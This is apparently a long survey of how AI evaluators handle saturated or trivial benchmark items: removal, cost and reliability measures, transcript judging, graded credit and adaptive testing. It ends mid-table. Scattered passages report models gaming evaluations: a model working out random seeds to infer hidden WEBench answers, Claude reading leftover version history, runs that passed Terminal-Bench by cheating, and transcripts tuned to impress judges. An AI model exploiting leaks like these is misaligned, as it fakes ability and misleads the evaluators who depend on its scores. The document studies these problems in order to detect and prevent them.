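The reason for removing items from ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark from 2019, was different: programs could solve some of them by brute force. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The best entry in a 2020 competition solved 20% of the hidden puzzles, but the teams together solved 49%. Most of the successful programs tried huge numbers of possible rules until one fitted the examples.

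Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, argue that puzzles this method can solve "provide no signal" about progress towards general intelligence, and they made resistance to it a design goal. The builders also removed from the evaluation sets every puzzle that someone had solved in the 2020 competition, according to the list of changes on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* page. The paper does not describe this removal. The rule is easy to apply but broad, since a team may have solved some of those puzzles by a better method. A puzzle that a search program can solve may still test reasoning in a model that does not search.

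At first, the harder benchmark separated systems less well than the original. In May 2025, seven systems that had scored between 17% and 56% on the first version all scored between 0.9% and 3% on the second, and Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% as mostly noise. Models released since then have scored far higher. Scores can evidently bunch at the bottom if too many easy items are removed, and at the top if too many are kept. The builders used puzzles that most people solved easily in the public training set.

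Replacement benchmarks have also become easy quickly. Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro and two other well-known benchmarks from its Intelligence Index in January 2026, 19 months after MMLU-Pro's release. According to VentureBeat, the highest score on the index fell from 73 to 50. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, because models had saturated it.

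Terminal-Bench's maintainers now try to avoid such wholesale replacement by removing a few items at a time. For version 4.0, they deleted eight of the 74 tasks, but only two because they were saturated. They counted a task as saturated only if every model in the latest generation of every model family solved it in all five attempts. The other six had problems such as published solutions or models that refused to attempt them. Because they also changed the time limits and repaired 19 tasks, developers had to run their agents again to get comparable scores.

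Every deletion also creates a need for new items, which *The Benchmark Ceiling* points out are increasingly hard to supply. Many people can write an easy question, but one that the best models can't answer may require an expert near the limits of human knowledge, and even experts may disagree about the answer. One alternative is to make the old items harder to pass. Eltahir and colleagues describe CircularEval, which asks the same multiple-choice question with the options in every rotated order and gives credit only if the model is right each time. For a question with four options, this reduces the chance of passing by guessing from 1 in 4 to 1 in 256.

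## The case for keeping trivial items

An item that every model passes can still reveal differences between models, even though its pass rate can't. Successful attempts can differ in their cost, duration and transcripts. People who want to keep saturated items say that evaluators should measure these differences instead of deleting the items as uninformative. Some also value easy items because they establish a minimum for what a model can do.

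### The objection to "retire and replace"

Nadgir and colleagues make the fullest version of this argument. They use "retire-and-replace" for the practice of dropping a benchmark when accuracy no longer separates the leading models, then writing a harder one. They accept that this may suit developers who compete on accuracy. But someone choosing an agent for real work also wants to know what it costs, whether it gives the same result twice, and how much of its success depends on the scaffold. A benchmark can still measure these things when the top accuracies are tied.

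The test case was CORE-Bench v1.1, the corrected set of 39 tasks in which agents reproduce results from research code. Twenty agents attempted the tasks, each a different combination of model, scaffold and settings. One passed all 39 tasks and five passed 38 (97.4%). With so few tasks, 38 passes are consistent with a true pass rate anywhere from 87% to 99.5%, so accuracy could not rank these six agents. On a second set of 19 tasks from different subjects, mostly engineering and physics, 12 agents scored between 84% and 100%, and the top five were again too close to separate.

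However, not all 20 agents were near the ceiling. The weakest passed only 20 of the 39 tasks, so at least 19 tasks still separated some agents. CORE-Bench v1.1 is therefore saturated for the leading agents but not for the whole group, and some of the evidence below depends on the tasks that still separate agents.

### Cost

The clearest result is that GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less than GPT-5.4, although both passed 38 tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex ran at its medium reasoning setting and GPT-5.4 at its high setting, both with OpenAI's Codex CLI as the scaffold. A buyer who saw only the accuracies would have no reason to prefer GPT-5.3-Codex.

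Cost is an imperfect measure of efficiency. Nadgir and colleagues also counted tokens, and the two measures related to accuracy in different ways. Providers charge different prices, and some scaffolds save money by reusing text that the model has already processed, while another never does. Dollar costs can also become outdated when a provider changes its prices, even if the agent stays the same.

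### Reliability and stated confidence

To measure reliability, the researchers ran five OpenAI models five more times each with Codex CLI. They checked how often repeated attempts at a task had the same outcome and how much the token count varied. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent on both measures.

For outcomes, this is partly arithmetic. If an agent passes a task with probability p, two attempts have the same outcome with probability

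p² + (1 − p)²

Two agents have less room to differ in consistency near the ceiling than in the middle of the scale. An agent that passes 50% of its attempts could pass the same half of the tasks every time, so that repeated attempts always agree, or it could have an even chance on every task, so that they agree only half the time. If an agent passes 93% of its attempts, repeated attempts agree at least about 87% of the time, however the failures are spread.

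After each attempt, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was. The agents passed 93% of the time, but their average confidence was 32.1%. They tended to report less confidence when more of their commands had failed, although the number of failed commands was unrelated to success. Someone who relied on these reports would waste a lot of time checking correct work. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this underconfidence, and easy tasks are a good place to find it, because an agent that passes nearly everything has little reason to report low confidence.

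The researchers also found that no agent's confidence distinguished its successes from its failures better than random guessing. This finding is weaker because it rests on few failures. If each of the five runs covered all 39 tasks, an agent made 195 attempts and failed about 14 on average, so a moderate ability to tell right answers from wrong ones would be hard to detect. A benchmark with more failures would give a better test.

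### Scaffolds that fail on different tasks

The scaffold comparison used three models. Each ran with each of three scaffolds: its developer's own (Claude Code or Codex CLI), the researchers' CORE-Agent, and the open-source OpenCode.

| Model | Developer's own scaffold | CORE-Agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3% | 100% | 82.1% |
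| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% | 51.3% | 84.6% |

CORE-Agent was the best scaffold for Opus 4.6 and by far the worst for GPT-5.4, so no single scaffold gives a fair ranking of the models.

Equal accuracies can also come from different failures. Opus 4.5 passed 32 of the 39 tasks with each of two scaffolds, CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 tasks. It failed seven tasks with each scaffold, so it must have failed only one task with both. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that scaffolds affect which tasks a model can solve. They add that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 would both have passed every task if given the right scaffold for each one.

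Luck could explain part of this. If the seven failures with each scaffold had fallen on tasks at random, the outcomes would have differed on about 11.5 tasks, close to the 12 observed. The scaffolds may have had unrelated weaknesses, or Opus 4.5 may have failed different tasks by chance. The researchers compared one run of each combination, so the count of 12 isn't enough to tell which. Picking the best of three results after the fact would also raise the score of an agent whose failures were random.

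The transcripts are better evidence that the scaffolds matter. All six failures caused by missing or incompatible software occurred with OpenCode, and 14 of the 18 cases of a wrong calculation or quantity occurred with CORE-Agent. But the runs also differed in time limits and, for some models, reasoning settings. OpenCode had 45 minutes per task and CORE-Agent had five hours. OpenCode ran out of time during repeated repairs in eight of its 20 failures, so a longer limit might have prevented some of them.

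An earlier post from the same team, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, reported a much larger effect on the original Hard tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 42% with CORE-Agent and 78% with Claude Code. The older Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points higher with CORE-Agent than with Claude Code. On version 1.1, the gap for Opus 4.5 is only about eight points. Changes to the faulty tasks, the grader or the settings may all have contributed to the smaller gap, so a comparison of scaffolds also depends on sound items.

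The researchers found another large difference by accident. GPT-5.1's accuracy on version 1.1 was about 40% higher with an older version of Codex CLI than with a newer one. With the newer CLI, the model issued about two-thirds as many commands and wrote a quarter as much text. A team that had retired the benchmark because the best agents passed nearly everything would have missed this drop in accuracy.

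### People working with and without an agent

Nadgir and colleagues argue that once agents pass nearly all the tasks, evaluators should also ask how much an agent helps a person. They ran a randomized study with five participants and 20 papers, half from machine learning and half from the social sciences. The participants tried to reproduce one published result from each paper, with a limit of three hours. Each made five attempts with an agent (GPT-5.4 with Codex CLI) and five without any generative AI, for a total of 50 attempts.

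To allow for slow participants and hard papers, the researchers fitted the equation

log(duration) = constant + effect of working alone + paper + participant

where the last two terms are adjustments for each paper and each person. The estimated effect of working alone was 0.7485. Since e^0.7485 is 2.11, people working alone took 2.11 times as long as people working with the agent. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 1.6 to 2.8.

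The true difference in time was probably larger, because five of the 25 sessions without an agent stopped at the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with one did. Results were no worse with the agent, as participants matched the published figure, exactly or within the permitted tolerance, in 18 sessions with it and 15 without. In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, it did everything after the initial setup on its own, so the study mostly compares people working without an agent to an agent working almost alone. In one of the other six, the agent worked out that training all the required models would take more than ten days and stopped to ask for guidance, and it and the participant then used already trained models.

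The study has several weaknesses. All five participants had helped write the paper and knew when they were using the agent, so their expectations could have affected how they worked. The machine-learning papers had all won awards and may have been better documented than most. The researchers selected only papers with available data and code in Python or R that they expected to run in under 45 minutes. They could compare their results only with the published ones, which had not been independently verified. The time saved also does not reflect what a person may learn about the code and data by reproducing a paper by hand.

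The study shows that a measurement other than accuracy can be valuable after accuracy saturates. Its main limitation as evidence about what to do with saturated items is that it did not use any. Its 20 papers were separate from the CORE-Bench tasks, so a team could have run the same study after deleting every item in CORE-Bench.

### Predicting ability from correct transcripts

A more direct argument for keeping saturated items is that their transcripts may show which model is stronger even when both pass. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tested this with past models, as if the harder items did not yet exist.

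The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release. In each test, they used seven or eight models from one half-year as references and estimated the abilities of eight models from the next. They counted an item as saturated if the three strongest reference models all answered it correctly, and used the remaining items to measure each model's actual ability with item response theory. The items came from benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

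The methods under test received only transcripts of correct answers to saturated items, with at most 100 items per field. If the transcripts had included wrong answers, a method could have done well just by counting mistakes, and the experiment would have shown nothing about how models succeed.

The most successful method was pairwise judging, in which a language model compares two transcripts at a time. It has four steps:

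1. The judge, one of the three strongest reference models, sees an item and two correct transcripts and says which came from the more capable model. It judges each pair in both orders, in case it favours the first or second position.
2. For each pair of models, the researchers count the wins. If model A wins w of n comparisons against model B, they compute L = log[(w + 1) / (n − w + 1)], which is positive if A wins more often than it loses.
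3. They compare the reference models with one another to find out how much L changes when the difference in ability grows by one unit. Call this number k.
4. They estimate a new model's ability as the reference model's ability plus L/k, and average these estimates over reference models and benchmarks, giving more weight to benchmarks on which the judge is more precise.

Suppose a new model wins 30 of 40 comparisons against a reference model. L is log(31/11), or about 1.04. If k is 0.8, the new model's ability is about 1.3 units above the reference model's.

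Over 16 new models, these estimates had a mean squared error of 0.26. The baseline, which gave every new model the average ability of the reference models, had an error of 1.37, or 5.27 times as large. Squaring exaggerates this improvement, as the typical error fell from about 1.2 units to 0.5, a factor of 2.3. The researchers also tried having a judge rate one transcript at a time, comparing numerical representations of the text, and counting simple features such as length and the number of tool calls. None of these methods had a mean squared error below 0.86, so the judges seem to use more than transcript length.

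The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that new models are no better than old ones. A harder comparison is with a forecaster who knows the new models' average ability but nothing about how they differ from each other. Based on the study's overall ability estimates, that forecaster's error in coding would have been roughly 0.6 for late 2025 and 0.1 for early 2026, compared with 0.17 and 0.11 for pairwise judging. In cybersecurity, it would have been about 0.1 in both periods, compared with 0.32 and 0.20 for pairwise judging. No real forecaster would know the average exactly, but the comparison suggests that much of the judges' success came from noticing that the new models were better as a group. It also suggests that only the late 2025 coding results give strong evidence that the judges could tell the new models apart.

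### Where the predictions failed

The judges did worst with the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In early 2025, five of the eight new models in the mathematics test were reasoning models. Judges from late 2024 underestimated their abilities by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The mean squared error was 6.20 for these five models and 0.24 for the other three. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the judges, the error for the reasoning models fell to 3.37, still far above 0.24. The method had learned how transcripts related to ability in older models, and the new models did not fit that pattern. It was inaccurate when ability jumped, which is when evaluators most need a good estimate.

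Pairwise judging also had less dramatic failures. In four of ten science and mathematics tests, going back to early 2024, it did no better than the baseline. Old reference models made the results especially misleading. For the early 2026 models in science, the error was 0.25 with references from the preceding half-year and 10.39 with references from 2023.

The definition of a saturated item also affects the result. Under the main rule, a weaker model could still fail some items counted as saturated. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* repeated the analysis with only the items that every reference model and every new model had solved. These are the items that supporters of removal most want to delete. The table gives the error of pairwise judging as a share of the baseline's error.

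| Field | Three strongest reference models must pass | All models must pass |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 33% | 118% |
| Mathematics | 32% | 81% |
| Coding | 7% | 19% |
| Cybersecurity | 19% | 40% |
| All four | 19% | 49% |

Overall, the improvement falls from fivefold to about twofold. In science, judging does worse than the baseline, perhaps because correct answers to short questions leave little to compare. It does much better in coding and cybersecurity, where agents can reach the same result in very different ways. The rule also changes which items count towards measured ability, so the two columns do not estimate exactly the same thing. Still, the case for keeping items that nobody fails is much stronger for long agent tasks than for science questions.

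The judges can reward flawed reasoning. In one of the study's examples, two models answered a physics question correctly, and the judge preferred the one with the fuller derivation regardless of which answer came first. The judge did not notice that this derivation contained a false statement about a sum of squares. If developers knew that judges were reading their models' transcripts, they could train models to write impressive derivations without making them more capable.

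### Transcripts that providers withhold

Pairwise judging needs transcripts, but many companies do not release their models' reasoning. Without that reasoning, the method's error more than tripled in coding, from 0.18 to 0.62, and rose by similar factors in cybersecurity and science. The main experiments therefore used recent models whose reasoning is public.

Pairwise judging can still be somewhat useful when the reasoning is hidden. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tested six closed models on coding, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and hid all models' reasoning from the judges. Pairwise judging beat the baseline for all six. Coding agents leave a record of commands and outputs, which judges can compare without seeing the reasoning. Judges have far less to compare when a closed model answers a science question in one line.

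The researchers estimate that judging also adds $55 to $105 to the cost of running the items for each half-year's models, because the judge has to compare each new model with every reference model. Spending about $6 was enough to beat the baseline in coding and cybersecurity, so an evaluator could keep a small sample of the saturated items.

### Shortcut items distort the other measurements

These arguments don't justify keeping shortcut items as they are. An agent that opens a leftover results file will probably finish sooner, use fewer tokens and give the same answer every time. It will look cheap to run and reliable only because it skipped the work, and it may rank above an agent that did the work. Nadgir and colleagues evidently agree, since they removed or edited the faulty CORE-Bench tasks before they measured anything else.

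Pairwise judging has a similar problem if some of the saturated items have shortcuts. A judge might notice that an agent copied an answer, but it could also mistake a short, confident transcript for a sign of ability.

### Whether harder items could do the same job

A defender of removal can reply that evaluators can measure cost and reliability on harder items too. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports costs for benchmarks that are far from saturated. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, two agents tied at 9.2%, but one cost $111.11 to run and the other $1.74. On the airline section of τ-bench, two agents tied at 56% and cost $42.11 and $11.36. The leaderboard also reports reliability separately from accuracy. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* measures cost and how bloated and wordy an agent's code is, on tasks where GPT-5.6 Sol meets the strictest standard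 only 14.29% of the time.

Evaluators have plenty of harder benchmarks to choose from. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) covers 54 benchmarks, and the best models exceed 90% on only 13 of them. It selects 12 of the 54, and every other benchmark ranks the models fairly similarly to at least one of those 12 (a correlation of 0.7 or more). This finding concerns accuracy, and costs may not follow the same pattern, but it weakens the claim that evaluators must keep running old benchmarks for lack of alternatives. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) recommends building a separate measure of cost into a benchmark from the start, with a goal that leaves room to improve on the reference solution. Evaluators could then keep measuring agents after the pass rate saturates.

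This reply works well for reliability, because a benchmark with more failures leaves more room for agents to differ in consistency. It works less well for cost. On SciCode, both agents failed on more than nine-tenths of the problems, so most of the money probably went on failed attempts, and the cheaper agent may simply have given up sooner. When two agents finish nearly every task, their costs show how much more a buyer would pay one than the other for finished work. An evaluator could compare costs only on the hard problems that both agents solved, but a pass rate of 9.2% would leave very few. A benchmark of medium difficulty would be a reasonable compromise.

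The reply is strongest against pairwise judging, which depends on harder items. The researchers needed those items to measure the reference models' abilities, and they needed the measurements to convert the judge's preferences into estimates. An evaluator who has the harder items can usually just run the new model on them. Pairwise judging is most useful when the new model passes even the harder items, or when running them would take too long. If the model passes them, nobody can check the estimate until someone writes still harder ones.

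## The case for repairing, rescoring or separating trivial items

A third view is that evaluators should find out why an item is trivial before deciding what to do with it. They should fix an item that has a shortcut, or drop it if no fix works. A saturated item needs no fixing, but evaluators can make the task harder, score how well an agent performs it, move the item to another suite, or run it only on models that might fail it.

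Repairing a benchmark's tests can by itself undo some apparent saturation. On SWE-bench Verified, stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median leading agent's previously passing patches. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* compared the top 30 agents before and after this correction and found that the number indistinguishable from the leader fell from 23 to five. The other 18 remained almost tied with one another, so the stricter tests did not restore a full ranking.

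### Making a task harder one step at a time

WEBench, the Weight Engineering Benchmark, tests whether language models can build, change and analyse neural networks by working directly on their weights, the numbers that determine what a network computes. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, describe how they built its 210 tasks, which form 56 families of related problems. They hardened each family against one model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in four steps:

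1. Build a task and check that it is sound. A stored answer must pass the grader, no file may leak the solution, guessing must succeed less than 1% of the time, and a fixed set of simple programs must fail.
2. Choose one design factor in advance, such as how badly a network is damaged.
3. Make versions of the task that differ only in that factor.
4. Run the model on several networks at each level and look for the level at which its pass rate falls.

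In one family, Astra had to merge two specialist image classifiers into a single network of the same size. Half of the retrained units in each specialist do nothing useful on photographs. In the harder versions, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani trained these idle units to respond to artificial images, so they looked important. Across the four difficulty levels, Astra passed 10, 7, 3 and 2 out of 10 attempts.

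A series of levels can be informative even if the model passes all of them. In 21 families, the networks' weights came from a program rather than from training, and Astra passed every instance at every level. Those items are saturated for Astra, but they show that the chosen factor made no difference to its pass rate over the range tested. In 20 other families, where the grader used real data that Astra had not seen, the average pass rate fell from 78% at the easiest level to 55% at the hardest.

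Shortcuts have to be removed before a task is made harder, because a harder task with the same leak may be just as easy to pass. In early versions of five WEBench families, training had left some of the networks' random initial weights unchanged. This made it possible to work out the seed, the starting number from which a computer generates its "random" numbers. Astra tried to do so on 25 instances and succeeded on 15, which could let it regenerate the initial weights and infer the hidden answers. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani excluded these passes and rebuilt the tasks. Astra's passes on one task, naming a classifier's shuffled outputs, then fell from four in five to none in five.

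The main drawback of hardening a task is that it can change what the task tests. At the higher levels of the merging task, a model also has to recognize decoy units. Two programs of 15 and 30 lines solved 29 of the 30 attempts at those levels, so most of the added difficulty seems to come from spotting the decoys. Someone who wants to merge ordinary networks might learn more from the easiest level.

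Hardened levels can also become outdated quickly. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani chose them by watching where Astra began to fail, so its overall pass rate of 83% describes these tasks and not weight engineering in general. They later took 30 instances on which Astra had done badly, passing only 13, and gave them to a newer version. Astra 6.2 passed 29. Part of that gap comes from choosing instances that Astra had failed, since it might have passed some of them on a second attempt. Even so, these hard items were nearly saturated one version later. They had also taken a lot of work to build, since Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani created 433 tasks and kept only 210.

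### Giving credit beyond a pass

Some items look saturated only because the grader discards information. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent must speed up a slow database query. The grader times the new query but records only whether it finished within a time limit, so a query that barely meets the limit gets the same mark as one that runs ten times faster.

*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* argues that much of the saturation in agent benchmarks comes from this kind of scoring, and proposes a graded score. The evaluator needs a quantity J that the task measures, such as speed, and two fixed points for comparison: a baseline value and the value that a human or expert solution reaches, called the reference. A result that fails the basic validity check scores 0. Otherwise,

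score = log(J / J_baseline) / log(J_reference / J_baseline)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3. Suppose the expert's program is four times as fast as the baseline. An agent's program that is twice as fast as the baseline scores 0.5, one that matches the expert scores 1, and one that is 16 times as fast scores 2.

The logarithm makes each doubling worth the same, whatever the unit of measurement, and stops a few tasks from dominating the average. On ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests, 79% of a score proportional to the raw quantity would have come from the top 5% of tasks, compared with 11% with the logarithm. The maximum of 3 is a convention with a similar purpose. Without it, a third of the total score on another benchmark, SWE-fficiency, would have come from a single task in which the expert's program was only 0.1% faster than the original.

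The paper examined released results from eight benchmarks, five of which record a suitable quantity for each run. It scored the same runs from these five in different ways and counted how many groups a statistical test could separate among the top ten models (seven on SWE-fficiency).

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Groups under pass/fail | Groups under graded credit |
|---|---|---|---|
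| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 47.8% | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune (faster numerical programs) | 70.6% | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (faster software projects) | 36.3% | 4 | 4 |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) | 10.8% | 4 | 3 |
| METR's tasks | 3.7% | 3 | Not available |

Graded credit helped most on ALE-Bench, which has never used pass/fail scoring. The researchers imposed a pass mark, the median human contestant's result, and this created the saturation that graded credit then removed. The two benchmarks in the table that officially use pass/fail, MLE-bench and METR's tasks, were not saturated, and graded credit did not help on MLE-bench. The table therefore shows that a pass mark can hide differences in performance, but not how often this happens in practice.

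The researchers also used ALE-Bench to test the usual alternative, a higher pass mark. When they raised the mark to the contest winner's score, the ten best recent models split into two groups, but 89% of the earlier models scored zero on every task. The graded score could separate models in both generations.

Partial credit helps distinguish between agents that fail a task, but not between agents that all solve it. Anthropic recommends it for tasks with several parts, since a support agent that identifies a customer's problem but fails to issue the refund has done better than one that fails at once. On ALE-Bench, partial credit capped at the reference left the top ten recent models tied, because they differed only above that level.

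The most direct evidence about a real pass/fail benchmark comes from a small experiment on Terminal-Bench. The researchers changed the graders of 13 tasks to print the quantity each grader already measured, and ran four models three times on each task. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the same number of runs. On one task that all three always passed, Opus 5's typical program was 10.9 times as fast as the starting point, compared with 1.3 times for the other two models. On another, which asks the agent to recover a model, the three models' typical errors ranged from 0.016 to 0.60.

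Differences this large on single tasks are hard to dismiss, but they did not produce a clear ranking. Graded credit separated only one of the three tied pairs, and that difference disappeared when the researchers looked only at passing runs. An agent that stops once it meets the limit may also be following its instructions rather than showing less ability. The printed quantities also made two runs that passed by cheating stand out.

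Graded credit requires a quantity worth measuring, and many items have none. For example, an agent either issues a refund that a customer should get or does not. Only 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks compare a quantity with a limit. The researchers found no such tasks in samples of 20 to 30 items from SWE-bench Verified, the computer-use benchmark OSWorld-Verified and a successor to τ-bench.

When a task's result can be measured as a quantity, graded credit can also make versions of a benchmark comparable. The evaluator keeps dated, fixed copies of the baseline and reference solutions and reruns them on the machine used to test new agents, so that faster hardware doesn't raise scores. In a trial on ALE-Bench, researchers linked an old half of the tasks to a harder new half by rerunning three reference agents. This was nearly as accurate as rerunning every old model, to within 1 to 3 points.

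### Moving passed items to a regression suite

Developers who test their own agents can keep two suites. Anthropic's guide distinguishes capability suites, which should start with a low pass rate, from regression suites, which should have a pass rate of nearly 100%. When an agent passes most of a capability suite, the items can "graduate" to a regression suite that runs continuously. They are then used to check whether the agent still does the task reliably, rather than whether it can do it at all. Descript, whose agent edits videos, runs separate suites for measuring quality and for regression testing.

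Moving trivial items to a separate suite keeps them from compressing scores, because nobody averages the two suites together. It also preserves tests that developers would need later. When Anthropic built tests of web search for Claude, it included questions that call for a search and questions that Claude should answer from memory. If Claude came to pass all the memory questions and the team deleted them, later changes could produce an agent that searches for almost everything without lowering its score.

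A regression suite is useful only if its items require the ability they are meant to test. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. An agent could keep passing an item with a leak like this after losing the ability, so evaluators need to check transcripts as well as the pass rate before moving an item into the suite.

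The suite also needs rules for interpreting a failure. If it has 100 items and the agent's true pass rate on each is 99%, the agent will pass all of them in only about 37% of runs. Developers would waste much of their effort if they investigated every failure, but they could miss a real loss by ignoring single ones. Running each failed item a few more times usually shows whether the agent has become worse at it. A single attempt at an item can still miss a serious decline, since an agent whose pass rate has dropped to 50% will pass half the time.

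All this takes continuing work. Anthropic found it most effective to have a dedicated team own the testing infrastructure while product teams and subject experts write most of the tasks. A regression suite that nobody owns will gradually accumulate items that no longer match the product. A high pass rate can hide this, because items that nobody has checked for months look the same as items that work.

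### Keeping a saturated dataset for comparison over time

Researchers who publicly compare many models have another reason to keep old items: earlier papers reported results on them. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 small open models on intent classification, the task of matching a request such as "Set an alarm for 7am" to one of a fixed list of actions. One of its datasets, SNIPS, has only seven possible actions, and 32 of the 41 models scored above 80% on it. BLOOM-7B scored 91.4% on SNIPS but only 0.208 out of 1 overall across the datasets.

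Ganesh and colleagues recommend giving SNIPS less emphasis and keeping it mainly for comparison with earlier work. In their overall score, they averaged SNIPS with two other academic datasets and counted the three as one of six equal groups. SNIPS therefore contributes one eighteenth of the total, rather than the one eighth it would contribute in a simple average of the eight datasets.

This reweighting kept the old results comparable with little effort, but it barely changed the rankings, which had a correlation of 0.995 and the same model in first place under both weightings. The grouping also reduced the weight of Banking77, even though no model exceeded 80% on that dataset. Giving SNIPS alone a lower weight, or reporting it separately, would have avoided this.

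### Choosing items to match the model

Adaptive testing keeps every item in the pool but runs only those likely to be informative about the model at hand. Schools already use the method for examinations. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, adapted it to language models using item response theory, fitted to earlier models' results. The test of a new model then proceeds as follows:

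1. Start with an initial estimate of the model's ability and run the item that is most informative at that level.
2. Update the estimate, which rises after a correct answer and falls after a wrong one.
3. Run the item that is most informative at the new estimate, usually a harder one after a success and an easier one after a failure.
4. Stop after a set number of items, or when the estimate is precise enough.

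In an adaptive test, a strong model quickly moves on to hard items and gets few easy ones, which remain available for weaker models. The test reports an estimate of each model's ability, because the share of correct answers would mean little when each model gets different items.

Hofmann and colleagues tested this on six models at many points during training, checking how well each result predicted a model's rank on another benchmark of the same ability. With 10 items per benchmark, the adaptive estimate was off by 10.1 places on average, against 20.0 for accuracy on 10 random items. With 500 items, the errors were 8.3 and 9.1 places. Adaptive tests of 100 items also contained far fewer mislabelled questions than random ones (0.01 on average, against 0.75), because mislabelled questions tend to have low discrimination.

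The method also delayed saturation. Over the last 30% of one model's training, its accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag items stopped improving, while its adaptive ability estimate kept rising. Such gains sometimes came mainly from the scoring rather than the choice of items. Across the benchmarks, estimating ability from 500 random items gave most of the same benefit, so an evaluator who can run many items could keep the selection random and change only the scoring.

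For agents, the potential savings are larger. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) report in *Agent Psychometrics* that an average run on SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500. They estimate separate abilities for the language model and the scaffold, then add the two to predict how well a new combination will perform. An adaptive test can start from that prediction instead of assuming an average agent.

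Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, replayed adaptive tests on 166 past runs of SWE-bench Verified, each time choosing the task whose difficulty was closest to the current ability estimate. After 25 of the 500 tasks, the estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with those from the full benchmark, compared with 0.95 for 25 random tasks. At the average cost per task, 25 tasks would cost about $18 to $25, though tasks matched to an agent's ability may well cost more.

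A correlation of 0.98 is easier to reach when runs range from almost no tasks solved to 79%, as these do. The predicted pass rate was off by 3.2 percentage points on average, and *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* puts the top ten within 3.6 points of each other. A short adaptive test can therefore show roughly where a new agent stands, but neither it nor the full benchmark can tell the leaders apart.

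The advantage of adaptive over random selection also shrinks as tests get longer. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, ten adaptively chosen items estimated scores on three safety benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. With 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

### What adaptive scores depend on

An adaptive score depends on the accuracy of the statistical model behind it. Bulut cites other researchers' warning that 30 test takers are too few to estimate item parameters well, and many agent benchmarks have fewer. A selection rule that uses discrimination makes this problem worse, because an item's information depends on the square of its discrimination. In OpenGameEval, for example, the drop in the highest discrimination under looser assumptions would cut maximum information by a factor of more than 20. Bulut's rule avoids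 this added problem by using only difficulty.

The estimates also become outdated. If no earlier model solved a group of items, the statistical model gives them all the same maximum difficulty. A much stronger model will soon reach those items, and there will be no good basis for choosing among them. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the statistical model regularly with new results.

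Adaptive testing also doesn't repair shortcuts. If only strong agents find an answer left in an item, the item will appear to have high discrimination, so the selection rule will choose it more often.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes a simpler rule that doesn't require fitting a statistical model. Evaluators run new agents only on tasks that were solved in 30% to 70% of past attempts. Across eight benchmarks, this cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and largely preserved the rankings. Predictions of absolute scores got much worse when the scaffold changed, so the rule suits evaluators who only need to rank agents.

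### What one company chose

Meta constantly tests a data-analysis agent that has tens of thousands of monthly users, and each run of the agent's 519-question benchmark takes about three hours. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) compares several ways of shortening the benchmark, using 287 runs to set them up and the next 287 to test them.

One method skipped questions that the agent had always passed, or always failed, over the previous week, and assumed the same result again. Even this strict rule still ran 82% of the questions, and the estimated score was off by 0.81 points on average. Running a random 77% of the questions gave a smaller error, 0.69 points. Skipping preserved the ranking of the runs very well (a correlation of 0.997), probably because runs on the same day reused the same assumed results. But a skipped question can't reveal that the agent has lost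 an ability.

Adaptive testing gave the most accurate scores. With 200 questions, its best version was off by 1.03 points, compared with 1.79 for random selection. She and Lin nevertheless deployed a fixed subset, which was off by about 1.4. They sorted the questions by difficulty, divided them into equal bands, and took the middle question from each, so the subset kept roughly the same share of easy questions as the full set.

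They preferred a fixed subset to an adaptive test for operational reasons. In an adaptive test, each question depends on the previous answer, whereas the questions in a fixed subset can run in parallel. A fixed subset also gives every version of the agent the same questions, so developers can see which ones a change broke. The subset chosen for one agent worked about as well on five other families of agents. She and Lin still advise developers to recalibrate the subset after major changes to the agent, and to run the full benchmark periodically to check how far the estimates have drifted.

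## Whether removing items changes which model looks better

Evaluators often delete trivial items to compare models more clearly. If two models with different scores both pass every deleted item, deletion widens the gap between their scores but doesn't change the evidence about which is better. If one of them fails some deleted items, deletion can reverse their order.

### The arithmetic of removal

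Suppose model A solves 82 of a benchmark's 100 items and model B solves 76. Both must solve at least 58 of the same items, since 82 + 76 is 58 more than 100. Suppose evaluators then delete 40 of the items both models solve, because every model passes them.

| | All 100 items | After deleting 40 |
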